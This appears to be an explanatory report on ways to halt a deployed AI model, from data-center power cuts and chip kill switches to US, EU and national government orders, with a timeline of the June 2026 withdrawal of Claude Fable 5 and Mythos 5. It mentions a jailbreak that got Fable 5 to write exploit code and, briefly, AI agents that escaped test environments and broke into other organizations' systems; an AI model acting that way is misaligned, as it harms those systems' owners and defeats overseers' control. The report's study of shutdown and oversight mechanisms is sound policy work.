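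If SpaceX withdrew all of that capacity overnight, Anthropic would probably have to ration Claude severely, at least until it moved chips from research. With 90 days' notice, it could look for replacements. Anthropic plans to replace short-term capacity with cheaper long-term capacity as its own facilities open, so a sudden withdrawal should matter less over time.

### Cutting the power

An operator can cut power at several scales. An administrator can usually switch off a single machine remotely, and a circuit breaker can cut power to a row of machines.

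An emergency power-off button, typically red, covered and near an exit, disconnects all the machines in a room, their backup batteries and usually the cooling. It is meant to protect people, such as firefighters about to spray water on electrical equipment. It works within seconds, but someone normally has to be in or near the room to press it, and a large site has many rooms. It also stops every other customer's work in the room. The machines may take hours to bring back, and some may not restart properly.

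Disconnecting a data center from the grid may not stop the model, because batteries take over immediately and generators usually start within a minute or so. The model keeps running as long as the generators have fuel. To stop the computation, somebody on site has to shut down the backup supply as well.

Some new data centers don't depend on the grid for their main electricity supply. Better Data Center Project's *How AI is powered* (2026) counts 177 gigawatts of planned gas generation dedicated to data centers. Many of these plants may never open, but where one does, the utility loses much of its ability to stop the site, and the plant's operator or fuel supplier gains some of that ability.

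Courts may be able to stop such a site through environmental law. In July 2026 a lawsuit sought a court order to make SpaceX shut down the gas turbines that power Colossus 2, on the grounds that it was running them without the required permits. According to TMTPost's Chinese-language report *SpaceX旗下Colossus数据中心遭关停令，450亿美元协议面临风险*, the lawsuit could endanger part of the Anthropic deal. TMTPost thought the court was likely to order the turbines off until SpaceX had its permits, but might first allow time to comply. Any effect on Claude would have been incidental to the permit dispute.

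### Texas Senate Bill 6

Texas has gone further than most places in requiring large data centers to have a switch that lets the utility cut their power. The requirement comes from Senate Bill 6, which the legislature passed in 2025 because of concerns about the electricity supply, not AI safety. In a February 2021 winter storm, millions of homes lost power while nearby industrial sites kept running. Travis Kavulla, a vice president of the power company NRG, told Utility Dive that the law could prevent a repeat.

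The mandatory part requires customers that need 75 megawatts or more, and that connect to the main Texas grid from the start of 2026, to install shutoff equipment before they connect. Colossus 1 needs four times that much power, so it would be covered if it were new and in Texas. Law360 lists exceptions for certain critical industrial customers and natural gas facilities.

The local utility may use the equipment during "firm load shed", when power is so short that the grid operator, ERCOT, orders utilities to cut customers off to prevent a wider collapse. The law also created a voluntary program in which large customers compete to be paid for using less power at certain times.

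ERCOT may have the milder option of directing the utility to make a large customer either run its backup generators or use less power. The Texas Legislature's *C.S.S.B. No. 6*, a House committee's version of the bill, gives it that authority. A data center that chose the generators would keep its models running.

That passage sets no notice period. According to the law firm Pillsbury, utilities must develop the procedures for cutting off large customers and should coordinate with those customers. Another firm, McGuireWoods, says the law leaves much of the detail to the state's utility commission, which opened a project on the subject in June 2025. How much warning a data center gets therefore depends largely on the commission's rules and the utility's procedures. The warning may be short, since utilities shed load when the grid is already in trouble.

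Nobody can use these provisions to stop a dangerous model while the grid is operating normally. But utility engineers will have the equipment to cut the power. If Texas wanted an emergency shutoff for AI, it would mainly have to change the law on when the utility may use that equipment, and deal with the data centers' own generators.

The law may also make models harder to halt. A developer that expects a utility to cut power to its Texas site during a storm has a strong reason to keep spare capacity elsewhere and to practice moving work there. The same preparations would keep a model running if someone closed the site to stop it.

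### Switches inside the chips

A switch built into a chip could in theory stop the chip wherever it is and whoever owns the building. In one widely discussed design, each chip would need a new digital license every few weeks or months, and would slow down or stop if the manufacturer or a government refused to renew it. The machine's owner couldn't override this switch, unlike the remote power control that data centers already use.

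Controls of this kind were still only a proposal in July 2025. Barnett and colleagues gave their lowest grade for readiness to controls that rely on special hardware in the chip and to chips that report their own location. They gave their top grade to tracking shipments and inspecting data centers, which are simpler ways to find chips. They do list chip kill switches among the data center controls that face no technological hurdle, but an operator would install and control those at its own site.

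The main advantage of a switch in the chip is that it could halt machines whose operator won't cooperate, including smuggled ones. But anyone who stole the signing keys might be able to shut down chips worldwide, including those that hospitals and banks depend on. A simple license also couldn't single out one model, so, like a circuit breaker, it would stop everything running on the chip. And chips with the switch would take years to replace the hundreds of thousands already in places like Colossus 1.

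A related idea is to make models that run only on particular hardware, so that a thief who copied the weights would also need the right chips. Barnett and colleagues put this idea at the lowest level of readiness too.

They also examined five plans for halting or restricting dangerous AI, including two of their own. All five need substantial control over chips, and most rely on technology at the lowest level of readiness. Their proposal to stop making advanced chips is one exception, since chip factories are few, expensive and hard to hide. It would limit future models but would not stop one that is already running.

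One proposal for an emergency is to locate a rogue system's machines, for instance by tracing its network address. Governments could prepare for this now with registers of large sites, regular inspections and a tested way to reach each site's operator at night. These measures don't need a new kind of chip and would cover chips already installed.

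## Government orders and national blocks

A government that wants to halt a hosted model usually has to order somebody else to do it, because governments don't run the servers behind Claude or ChatGPT. An order to the developer can stop the model everywhere, while an order to internet providers can only stop their own customers from connecting.

| Order | Who receives it | What use it reaches | How soon it binds |
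|---|---|---|---|
| US "is informed" letter | A company the Commerce Department names | Exports of the named model, which the department took in June 2026 to include use by foreign nationals anywhere | When the company receives it |
| European Commission measure under the AI Act | The model's developer | Supply of the model in the EU | Normally after at least two weeks |
| Data protection order, as in Italy | The company that runs the service | Processing of personal data from people in the country | At once, if the authority so decides |
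| Network block, as in Indonesia and Malaysia | Internet providers | Connections to listed addresses through those providers | As each provider applies it |

A government order can cut off more people or fewer people than it was meant to. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using two models, and Americans lost access too. In January 2026 Indonesia blocked the chatbot Grok nationwide, but people there could still reach it in several ways.

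### The US "is informed" letter

On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter about Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time, according to Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026). From then on, Anthropic needed a license to export, reexport or transfer either model, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The requirement covered foreign persons worldwide, including Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. In practice, a foreign person is anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident.

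The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the Export Administration Regulations, which govern what US companies may send abroad. Most of these rules are public and apply to everyone, but BIS can also notify a single company, in a confidential "is informed" letter, that it now needs a license for a particular kind of transaction. BIS has sent such letters to Nvidia about chip sales to China.

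The letter takes effect immediately because BIS doesn't have to publish a proposed rule and wait for comments. The company can apply for a license, but the transaction is illegal until it gets one. According to the law firm HSF Kramer, Commerce gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply.

BIS can also skip review by other departments. According to S&P Global (2026), its head, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee in July that the June letter had no interagency review and didn't need one. Commerce can therefore impose a license requirement alone, but the State, Defense and Energy departments also review export license applications, so a company that applies normally has to satisfy several departments. Kessler said the letter was based on the government's own evaluation of the risk, and pointed to a testing center elsewhere in Commerce as the body that makes such assessments.

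Commerce cited two legal grounds. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The other is section 744.22 of the regulations, which lets BIS require a license when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia.

The order was broader than the second ground, which concerns the intelligence services of a few countries. It applied equally to an accountant in Canada. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave Commerce some factual basis for worrying about foreign military intelligence. But the firm says it was unprecedented to extend the order to every foreign person, whatever their country or purpose.

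The order also covered people who used the models through other software, without a Claude account. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warned companies to look for internal tools and agents that sent requests to either model, since foreign employees might be using them. Anthropic had no reliable way to determine the nationality of its own users or its customers' users, and it withdrew both models for everyone.

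HSF Kramer notes that Anthropic has since updated its privacy policy to say it may collect citizenship and nationality data. With such data, Anthropic could obey a similar order in future by cutting off only foreign users, though every American user would then have to prove their nationality to keep access.

Commerce addressed the letter to Anthropic, but AWS runs its own copy of Claude on Bedrock. An "is informed" letter binds the company that BIS informs, so it is debatable whether this one also bound AWS. AWS would still have taken a large legal risk by continuing to sell a model it knew was under export controls.

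### Is using a model an export?

Commerce's authority depends on what counts as an export. Rozenshtein separates three things the government might be trying to control: the model's weights, the text it produces, and access to the running model.

The weights fit most easily into export law because they are the technology itself. But ordinary users never receive them, so a control on the weights would mainly affect foreign employees at Anthropic. Rozenshtein warns that it could shut out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem the government was worried about. When a cloud platform loads the weights in a data center abroad, that looks much more like an ordinary export, because somebody has to send the file across a border.

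Even for model weights, export rules have loosened. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule created an export classification for certain model weights in January 2025. That May, the Trump administration announced it would not enforce the rule, and Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that BIS formally removed the classification in November 2026.

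Whether the regulations cover a model's outputs is a harder question. They define technology as information needed to develop, produce or use a controlled item. If a model wrote instructions for a controlled cyberweapon, those instructions might count as technology, and the user would plainly have received them. But in its letter, Commerce named the models rather than particular outputs, and didn't identify the controlled items those outputs would help someone make. Most of Fable 5's answers have nothing to do with weapons. To justify banning all its answers, Commerce would have to argue that Anthropic's filters were too weak to separate the dangerous ones from the rest, a claim Anthropic disputed.

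Most of the legal argument is about access, because that is what Commerce stopped. For a user in France, the question is whether answering their request sends anything controlled out of the United States. For a French citizen in Boston, Commerce has to rely on the "deemed export" rule. Under this rule, a company that releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States has exported it to that person's home country. A typical example is a foreign engineer who studies controlled designs at a US firm.

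Commerce evidently thought the rule covered use of a hosted model. In a second letter, on 26 June, it exempted certain organizations and their foreign employees from the license requirement for Mythos 5, expressly including deemed exports, according to the passage quoted in Reddie (2026), *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*.

BIS had long taken a different view, stating in advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software was not an export. The law firm alert Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) lists the conditions: foreign users can't download the software, and they receive no code, license key or controlled technology. Someone chatting with Fable 5 seems to meet all of them, since they send a question and get text back without seeing the weights or the source code.

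*Is Access to Fable an Export?*, a Harvard Law Review blog essay, also cites BIS's 2016 explanation that a theoretical chance of accessing technology is not a release. For a release to occur, the user has to learn something about the technology itself.

According to the essay, the government will probably respond by citing distillation, in which someone sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains another model on its answers. The argument is that if enough answers can transfer a model's abilities, then giving someone access to the model gradually releases the technology. Anthropic has itself accused DeepSeek and other foreign laboratories of extracting Claude's abilities in this way.

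The essay's objection is an analogy with ordinary software. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and computers run a converted version called object code. The deemed-export rule does not cover object code, even though an engineer can, with a lot of effort, work backwards from it to something like the source. By the same reasoning, the rule should not cover a chat with Claude, even though someone could use many such chats for distillation.

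Distillation may give away more than the average attempt to reverse engineer a program, because a distiller can make a useful copy without recovering the original weights. That supports limiting bulk queries or banning particular laboratories, but it does little to justify cutting off someone who asks a few questions a day.

Anthropic could also have invoked an exception for widely disseminated software, which an essay in the Harvard Law Review describes as plausible. This argument seems weaker than the one about access, because nobody outside a few companies could get a copy of Fable 5, even though anyone could use it.

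Under the law as it stood in June, Commerce had a good case for controlling the weights and perhaps some outputs, but a weak case for treating all use as an export.

### What Congress and BIS have done about remote access

On 12 January 2026 the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 for the Remote Access Security Act, which would let the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) regulate remote access to controlled items as well as their export. CM Trade Law's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026) noted at the time that BIS didn't consider cloud computing services to be exports. The bill was still moving through Congress on 30 July, according to Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026).

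Mayer Brown takes the bill as evidence that BIS lacked this power when it wrote to Anthropic. A vote in one chamber can't settle what an existing law means, and lawmakers sometimes pass bills to confirm powers an agency already has. Still, Commerce's position is harder to defend when so many lawmakers thought a new law was needed. The bill grew out of concern about Chinese companies renting advanced chips, but IAPS's policy brief *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* suggests it could also change how BIS interprets its authority over AI models.

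A BIS rule in force since 19 November 2026 requires a company to get a license to supply advanced chips if it knows that a data center will use them to provide large amounts of computing to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. The requirement depends on the chips and what the data center does with them, and it doesn't make each request to a hosted model an export. In Wiley's view, the rule narrows BIS's old position on remote access but doesn't entirely overturn it.

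The rule also allows much more time to comply than the letter, which gave Anthropic 90 minutes. Data centers that were already serving such companies on a large scale have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a license or face restrictions on future exports.

### The lawsuit of 23 June

Anthropic didn't challenge the letter in court, but one of its customers did. Legion LegalTech, a legal technology company with employees in Canada, had built its platform on Fable 5. On 23 June it asked a federal court in Washington to vacate the order and signaled that it would also seek an injunction against enforcement, The Next Web (2026) reported. Legion argued in its complaint that Commerce had exceeded its powers under the Export Control Reform Act, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). It also argued that Fable was "informational material", which US sanctions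 law protects from some government controls.

Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June, a week after Legion sued. Legion dropped the case after international access returned, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), a notice from Spencer Fane, the firm that represented Legion. No court decided whether using a hosted model is an export, so Commerce could send another such letter and make the same argument.

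The controls lasted 18 days. A judge can block an order faster than that in an emergency, but someone has to ask within the first day or two, and judges tend to be cautious about national security. Anthropic was best placed to ask but negotiated instead. HSF Kramer suggests that other companies may do better by negotiating too. That is probably sound advice for a company that wants its product back quickly, but if every company follows it, the legal question may stay open for years.

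### Requests without an order

In June, the US government also limited a model's release without sending a letter. OpenAI had planned an open launch for GPT-5.6, but at the government's request it released the model on 26 June only to a small group of trusted partners. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, cites an Axios report of 8 July that the administration had cleared a broad launch. The request therefore delayed the full launch by about 12 days.

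OpenAI could legally have refused. An executive order of 2 June invites developers to show the government their models up to 30 days before release, and it expressly rules out mandatory licensing. But OpenAI had just seen Anthropic lose two models in one evening. Kessler said at the July hearing that BIS could restrict the models of a company that didn't follow the voluntary path, and that companies now knew this.

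The Center for American Progress, a think tank strongly critical of the administration, calls this licensing in all but name. That seems fair for a developer launching a new model. A request like this is less effective against a model that people already depend on, because the developer would have to take it away from customers and explain why. A request also gives customers no order to challenge in court.

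### The European Commission's power

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, a category that includes Claude and GPT. *Article 93* of the Act allows the Commission to request that a developer restrict a model's availability on the market, withdraw the model or recall it. A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

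Only the Commission enforces these rules, through its AI Office. A national regulator that wants a model taken off the market under them has to ask the Commission (*EU AI Act*, Article 88). For models on the market before August 2025, the enforcement powers begin only in August 2027, according to PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers*. That later date doesn't apply to Fable 5 and the other models released in 2026, so the Commission can act on them now.

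A case would probably go through these steps:

1. The AI Office asks the developer for documents and information.

2. It evaluates the model, if necessary with outside experts. A regulation in force since 10 August covers how developers must give access and how the Commission chooses the experts, according to Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

3. It may open a "structured dialogue" with the developer. If the developer offers commitments to reduce a serious risk, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter, under the Act's *Article 93*.

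4. If that fails, the Commission tells the developer what it intends to require and hears its response.

5. The Commission requests the measure, and can fine the developer for ignoring it.

The Commission could skip some of these steps. The dialogue is optional, and Article 93 requires a prior evaluation for measures to reduce a systemic risk but doesn't expressly require one for a withdrawal. The developer's right to be heard is harder to skip. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94* reproduces a passage that gives developers the same procedural rights as companies in EU product safety cases. Those companies normally get at least 10 working days to respond, except in urgent cases.

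So the shortest ordinary route takes a little over two weeks, and a contested case would probably take months. The Commission's March 2026 draft procedural regulation also provided for interim measures in urgent cases, according to LexisNexis' *Commission consults on EU AI Act implementing regulation for evaluations and proceedings*. These could shorten the wait considerably. The US letter is still faster, since Commerce doesn't have to hear from the company first.

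The Article 93 power applies to developers based anywhere, but only for what they supply in the EU. The European Commission's guidance applies the rules to any developer that places a model on the EU market, wherever it is based. Springlex's *Article 93 Power to request measures*, an annotated copy of the provision, includes the definition of making a model available, which covers supply on the EU market. A US company could therefore obey a withdrawal order by refusing customers in the EU and still serve everyone else.

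The developer might not be able to carry out the order alone. For a Claude model on Bedrock, for instance, Anthropic would have to ask AWS to stop offering it to Europeans.

The Commission does not appear to have ordered the restriction, withdrawal or recall of any model. Its first cases are likely to concern agents from OpenAI and Anthropic that escaped test environments and broke into other organizations' systems, including Hugging Face's. It sent both companies requests for information in October, partly to find out whether the agents had affected any organizations in the EU.

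Formal investigations could begin in December 2026 or slip to January, according to a Bloomberg report described in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Commission said, as reported on 6 December, that it had only sent requests for information and was assessing the replies.

Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents, as Constantin reported in October (*‘AI must remain under human direction’*, 2026). The Act exempts research, and the agents escaped during tests. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

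OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face intrusion in July, and about five months have passed without a formal case. That is slow, but the delay is weak evidence of how fast the Commission could withdraw a dangerous model, because it has been investigating how two companies test their models. No one has reported that it is trying to take one off the market.

### Italy and ChatGPT

In 2023, an order from Italy's data protection authority, Garante privacy, led to ChatGPT being switched off across the country in about a day. The order, dated 30 March and published the next day, required OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy immediately. The authority objected that OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting so much personal data to train its models, didn't properly inform people about the collection and didn't check users' ages. A recent data breach had also exposed some users'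 conversation titles and payment details.

OpenAI blocked access itself on 31 March by refusing connections that appeared to come from Italy. The authority did not ask internet providers to block anything. OpenAI also offered refunds to Italians who had paid for ChatGPT in March. OpenAI had 20 days to explain how it would comply, and could be fined up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide turnover.

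A service can estimate a user's location from their network address. A virtual private network (VPN) gets around this by routing the user's traffic through a server in another country. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, found that Italians' use of tools for bypassing blocks rose significantly after ChatGPT became unavailable in Italy.

The Italian order stopped OpenAI's chatbot, the best-known product, but left other routes to similar models open. OpenAI's programming interface still worked, and a developer soon used it to build a replacement called PizzaGPT. Microsoft's Bing also kept offering Italians a chatbot based on an OpenAI model.

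In April the authority said OpenAI could restore ChatGPT in Italy if it published a clear notice about its use of data, let people object to the use of their data for training, offered ways to correct or delete false information, and asked Italian users to confirm their age. Stronger age checks could follow. OpenAI met enough of these conditions to reopen ChatGPT on 28 April, two days before the deadline.

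The speed depended on OpenAI's cooperation. When the same authority gave DeepSeek a similar order in 2025, the company denied that European data law applied to it.

### Indonesia, Malaysia and Grok

Indonesia and Malaysia blocked xAI's Grok at the network level. In early January 2026, people were using Grok to turn photographs of real women and children into sexualized images, much of it on X, the social network Grok is built into. Indonesia's communications ministry announced a temporary block on 10 January, and Malaysia's communications regulator followed on 11 January.

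Before the block, Malaysia's regulator sent notices to X and xAI on 3 and 8 January asking for effective safeguards. It found the replies inadequate because they relied mainly on users to report harmful images after they were made. The block came eight days after the first notice.

Internet providers often block a website through the domain name system (DNS), which translates website names into numerical addresses. The provider's DNS server stops giving out the right address. This is quick and requires nothing from the developer, but users can get around it by switching to another DNS server in their device's settings or by using a VPN. After the Malaysian block, Grok's own account on X posted that it was easy to bypass with these methods.

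A bigger gap was that neither country blocked X itself, so people there could still use Grok through it. Blocking only Grok at the network level would have been difficult, because X sends Grok's answers through the same service as everyone's posts. The two governments would have had to block all of X, which would have cut off millions of people who had nothing to do with the images. X could have turned off Grok, or only its image tool, in each country.

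| | ChatGPT in Italy | Grok in Indonesia | Grok in Malaysia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access cut | 31 March 2023 | 10 January 2026 | 11 January 2026 |
| Who cut it | OpenAI | Internet providers | Internet providers |
| Other ways in | VPNs, the programming interface, Bing | VPNs, X | VPNs, other DNS servers, X |
| Access restored | 28 April 2023 | 1 February 2026 | 23 January 2026 |
| Length | 28 days | 22 days | 12 days |
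| Basis for restoring it | Privacy notices, user rights and an age check | Written commitments from X, with continued supervision | Safety measures by X, with continued monitoring |

In mid-January X announced limits on Grok's editing of pictures of real people. Malaysia lifted its block after X put the safety measures in place. After X described its planned improvements in a letter, Indonesia restored access conditionally and reserved the right to block Grok again.

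The blocks may have been more effective at pressuring X than at halting the model. Other governments were pressing X at the same time, so how much these two governments contributed is unclear. The harmful images came from one feature, which X could restrict and internet providers couldn't. A government facing a similar problem would do well to first order the developer to disable the feature, as Malaysia in effect tried to, and block network access only if the developer doesn't respond.

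## The June 2026 withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June 2026 and withdrew both from all customers that Friday night, after the Commerce Department put them under export controls. Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) says that before these controls, the US government had never explicitly limited the release of a frontier model.

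Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shared the same underlying model. Anthropic offered Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards. It gave Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, to a few partners in Project Glasswing, a program in which selected organizations use Anthropic's strongest models to find and fix weaknesses in software.

### Amazon's warning

Amazon's researchers found a jailbreak while testing Fable 5 in its first days, and Amazon promptly told Anthropic. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the researchers' prompts got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit that vulnerability.

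The government heard about the finding on Thursday 11 June. In Herrera and Nolan's account, this was almost an accident. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it on a call with White House officials about something else. They encouraged him to take it to the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and he did so that day. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) makes the warning sound more deliberate: Amazon called officials on Thursday night to share a report, and at least five other companies called that evening or the next morning.

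Amazon had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, and AWS hosted Fable 5 on Bedrock. AWS could have suspended the model there by itself, which would have stopped access only through Bedrock, but no public account suggests it did so before the order. Jassy's call led to a halt on all routes, though Herrera and Nolan couldn't establish whether he expected this. He also told Bessent he was worried about the hacking abilities of every frontier model, including those of other companies.

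The government took about a day to act on Amazon's warning, but some officials had wanted such an order for longer. A few weeks earlier, officials had threatened Anthropic with export controls after learning that a foreign telecommunications company with suspected links to China had access to Mythos. A source close to Anthropic told Herrera and Nolan that the company quickly cut off that customer when the government asked. According to a Washington Post report that they cite, the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency controls even before Fable 5 came out.

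Anthropic thought the jailbreak was minor. In its tests, less capable models, including Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried, even the small Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code. Katie Moussouris, head of the security company Luta Security, read Amazon's report at Anthropic's invitation and told Axios that the researchers had asked the sort of questions people defending software normally ask.

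If so, the jailbreak gave an attacker very little that other models didn't already offer. But officials were worried about more than this jailbreak. David Sacks, a White House adviser, argued that if Fable's safeguards failed, the public would have Mythos and its advanced hacking abilities. Amazon's report was weak evidence of such a failure, because nobody had shown that the jailbreak unlocked those abilities.

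### Did Anthropic refuse to act?

The two sides disagree about what happened on Friday before the letter arrived. An administration official told Axios that the government spent hours early that day trying to persuade Anthropic to pull the model. A source at Anthropic told Axios that on a 1 p.m. Eastern call, the government gave the company 90 minutes to take down both models, citing a "national security threat" without giving details. According to Herrera and Nolan's source, the government had given no earlier sign that it saw the export of Fable as such a threat.

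Sacks gave the administration's version in a post on X that weekend. He wrote that it had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that "Dario refused." Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) quotes a source familiar with the administration's thinking, who described Anthropic's first position as "no, we're not going to do anything". A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had not refused to resolve the issue.

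Anthropic didn't withdraw the models when first asked, since they were still running that evening. Whether it refused to fix the jailbreak is harder to tell, partly because nobody has published the exact request. Zvi Mowshowitz pointed out at the time in his newsletter, thezvi, that a company can easily block one known technique but can't guarantee that nobody will ever find another. Amodei could have refused to give that guarantee and still been willing to block the technique.

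Anthropic later trained a filter against this technique and announced the result 18 days after the order. It could hardly have trained and tested such a filter within the 90-minute deadline. It might have managed a cruder measure, such as refusing nearly all requests to look for flaws in code, which would have annoyed many programmers but kept Fable 5 available for everything else. No public account mentions either side proposing this.

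The letter came at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time. Herrera and Nolan report that in it, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick warned that Anthropic could face criminal and civil penalties if it broke the new license requirement. The legality of that requirement is disputed.

### When the models stopped

Several companies posted notices that night. IsDown's *We've suspended access to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5* (2026) preserves the notice from Anthropic's status page. The notice's timestamp gives no time zone, but UTC fits the other evidence. Pingoru, a site that tracks outages, copied the notices for Bedrock (*Amazon Bedrock — N. Virginia*, 2026), Notion (*In compliance with Anthropic and US policy, we have disabled Fable 5*, 2026) and Netlify (*AI Gateway*, 2026). The best evidence of when use stopped comes from the script Willison ran that evening.

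| Event | Time (UTC) | Time since the letter |
|---|---|---|
| Government sets 90-minute deadline by phone | 12 June, 17:00 | 4 h 21 min before |
| Deadline passes | 12 June, 18:30 | 2 h 51 min before |
| Anthropic receives the letter | 12 June, 21:21 | 0 |
| Anthropic's status notice | 13 June, 00:50 | 3 h 29 min |
| Amazon Bedrock's notice | 13 June, 01:26 | 4 h 5 min |
| Willison's last successful request | 13 June, 01:58 | 4 h 37 min |
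| Willison's first failed request | 13 June, 01:59 | 4 h 38 min |
| Notion's notice | 13 June, 03:04 | 5 h 43 min |
| Netlify's notice | 13 June, 08:25 | 11 h 4 min |
| GitHub's notice | Dated 12 June, no hour | Unknown |
| Removal from Microsoft 365 Copilot | By 15 June | Unknown |
| Halt on Google Cloud | No public time found | Unknown |

A notice could come before or after use actually stopped. Anthropic's notice was titled "We've suspended access", but Willison could still use Fable 5 in Anthropic's chat app and coding agent 11 minutes later, and through the programming interface for more than an hour. When Netlify posted its notice that requests were failing, they had probably been failing for more than six hours, since about 02:00.

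Willison tested only one account on one route. Anthropic may have cut off other customers somewhat earlier or later, and no comparable test seems to exist for Bedrock, Google Cloud or Foundry. Axios reported that users lost access by about 10 p.m. Eastern, which matches Willison's result of 9:59.

GitHub (2026) added its notice to the post that had announced Fable 5 three days earlier. If GitHub dates such notices in Pacific time, it posted this one before 07:00 UTC on 13 June, less than ten hours after the letter. HubSite 365's *M365 Copilot* (2026) does not give the hour of the removal from Microsoft's office software.

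Some accounts, including *Public access delays to intelligence & the Claude Fable 5 ban* (lifearchitect, 2026), wrongly say that Anthropic pulled the models within 90 minutes. The Anthropic source says the 90 minutes began with the 1 p.m. call, which means Fable 5 was still responding about seven and a half hours after they ended. Even if they had begun with the letter, they would have ended at 22:51 UTC, and Willison's requests worked for another three hours.

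If Commerce is right that using a hosted model counts as an export, Anthropic was exporting without a license for more than four and a half hours after the letter arrived. Anthropic appears to have faced no penalty for this.

### Why everyone lost access

CADE Project's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* notes that the order didn't require a general shutdown. Anthropic could legally have kept serving Americans, but it had no reliable way to check anyone's nationality in real time, and the order allowed no time to build one.

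Blocking network addresses outside the United States would have been quick but insufficient, because the order also covered foreigners inside the country, such as a French engineer in Boston. Limiting Fable 5 to American companies would have had the same problem, because those companies employ foreigners. With criminal penalties possible, withdrawing the models from everyone was the only safe option that evening. The withdrawal affected a model that Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes as deployed to hundreds of millions of people.

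Anthropic's other models stayed available because Lutnick's letter, quoted in News Times (2026), named only the Mythos and Fable models. An administration official told Axios that the government did not regard other models as national security threats, because none surpassed the standard Mythos had set. Anthropic could also remove Fable 5 without affecting the other models, because they were separate models under separate names.

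As a result, the halt did little to prevent the behavior described in Amazon's report. The error message Willison received recommended Opus 4.8, one of the models that Anthropic says could find the same vulnerabilities. The withdrawal did put Fable's stronger hacking abilities out of public reach, in case somebody found a better jailbreak.

New requests to the programming interface failed with an error. The effect on sessions that were already open is less well documented. Each message in a conversation is a new request, so a user partway through a chat could presumably read the earlier answers but not get another from Fable 5. An agent also makes a new request at each step, so one without a fallback would have stopped at its next step. This was a bigger loss for agents, since Amazon had advertised Fable 5 as able to work for days at a time. Notion moved its customers' agents to Opus 4.8.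 Anthropic hasn't said publicly whether it let answers already in progress finish.

### Who used which switch

| Party | What it did | Who lost access |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, by 10 June | Removed Fable 5 from its internal Copilot menu | Its own staff |
| Commerce Department | Imposed a license requirement on Anthropic | Foreign persons, on paper |
| Anthropic | Turned off both models on its own service and asked AWS to revoke access | All its direct customers |
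| AWS | Revoked access on Bedrock at Anthropic's request | All Bedrock users in all regions |
| GitHub, Notion and Vercel | Suspended Fable 5 in their products | Their own customers |

Within a day of Fable 5's launch, Microsoft had stopped its own staff from using the model, without asking anyone. The reason was data storage, not hacking. Anthropic kept Fable 5's prompts and answers for 30 days to look for misuse, which conflicted with Microsoft's rule against such storage, according to InfoQ (2026). Microsoft continued to offer the model to its customers.

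Anthropic had to ask AWS to revoke access on Bedrock. AWS told customers in its notice that Anthropic had requested the revocation for all users in all regions to support compliance with the directive. Amazon had helped to start the events that led to the order, but according to the public record, it revoked access only after Anthropic asked.

Neither company has published when Anthropic made the request. AWS posted its notice 36 minutes after Anthropic's, so they seem to have coordinated well. That is reassuring about a case where both wanted to obey the same order, but it is much weaker evidence of how fast AWS would act if only Anthropic wanted a halt and AWS doubted it was necessary.

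Anthropic must also have halted Fable 5 on Google Cloud and Foundry, or had the platform operators halt it, because on 30 June it promised to restore access on both. Halting it was probably simpler on Foundry, where Anthropic runs its most capable models itself.

Distributors further down the chain had less to decide. Vercel's *Claude Fable 5 access suspended on AI Gateway* cites the government's directive as the reason, but Lutnick had written only to Anthropic. Once Anthropic and the cloud platforms had stopped serving Fable 5, no distributor could reach it, so removing it from their menus mainly spared their customers error messages.

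### The halt time

The days before the order and the hours after it involved different people, so it helps to count them separately.

| Step | Period | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | From the launch at the earliest to Amazon's warning to officials | About 2 days or less |
| The government's decision | From the warning to the letter | About 1 day |
| Anthropic's decision and preparation | From the letter to the status notice | 3 h 29 min |
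| Propagation on Anthropic's programming interface | From the status notice to the first failed request | 1 h 9 min |
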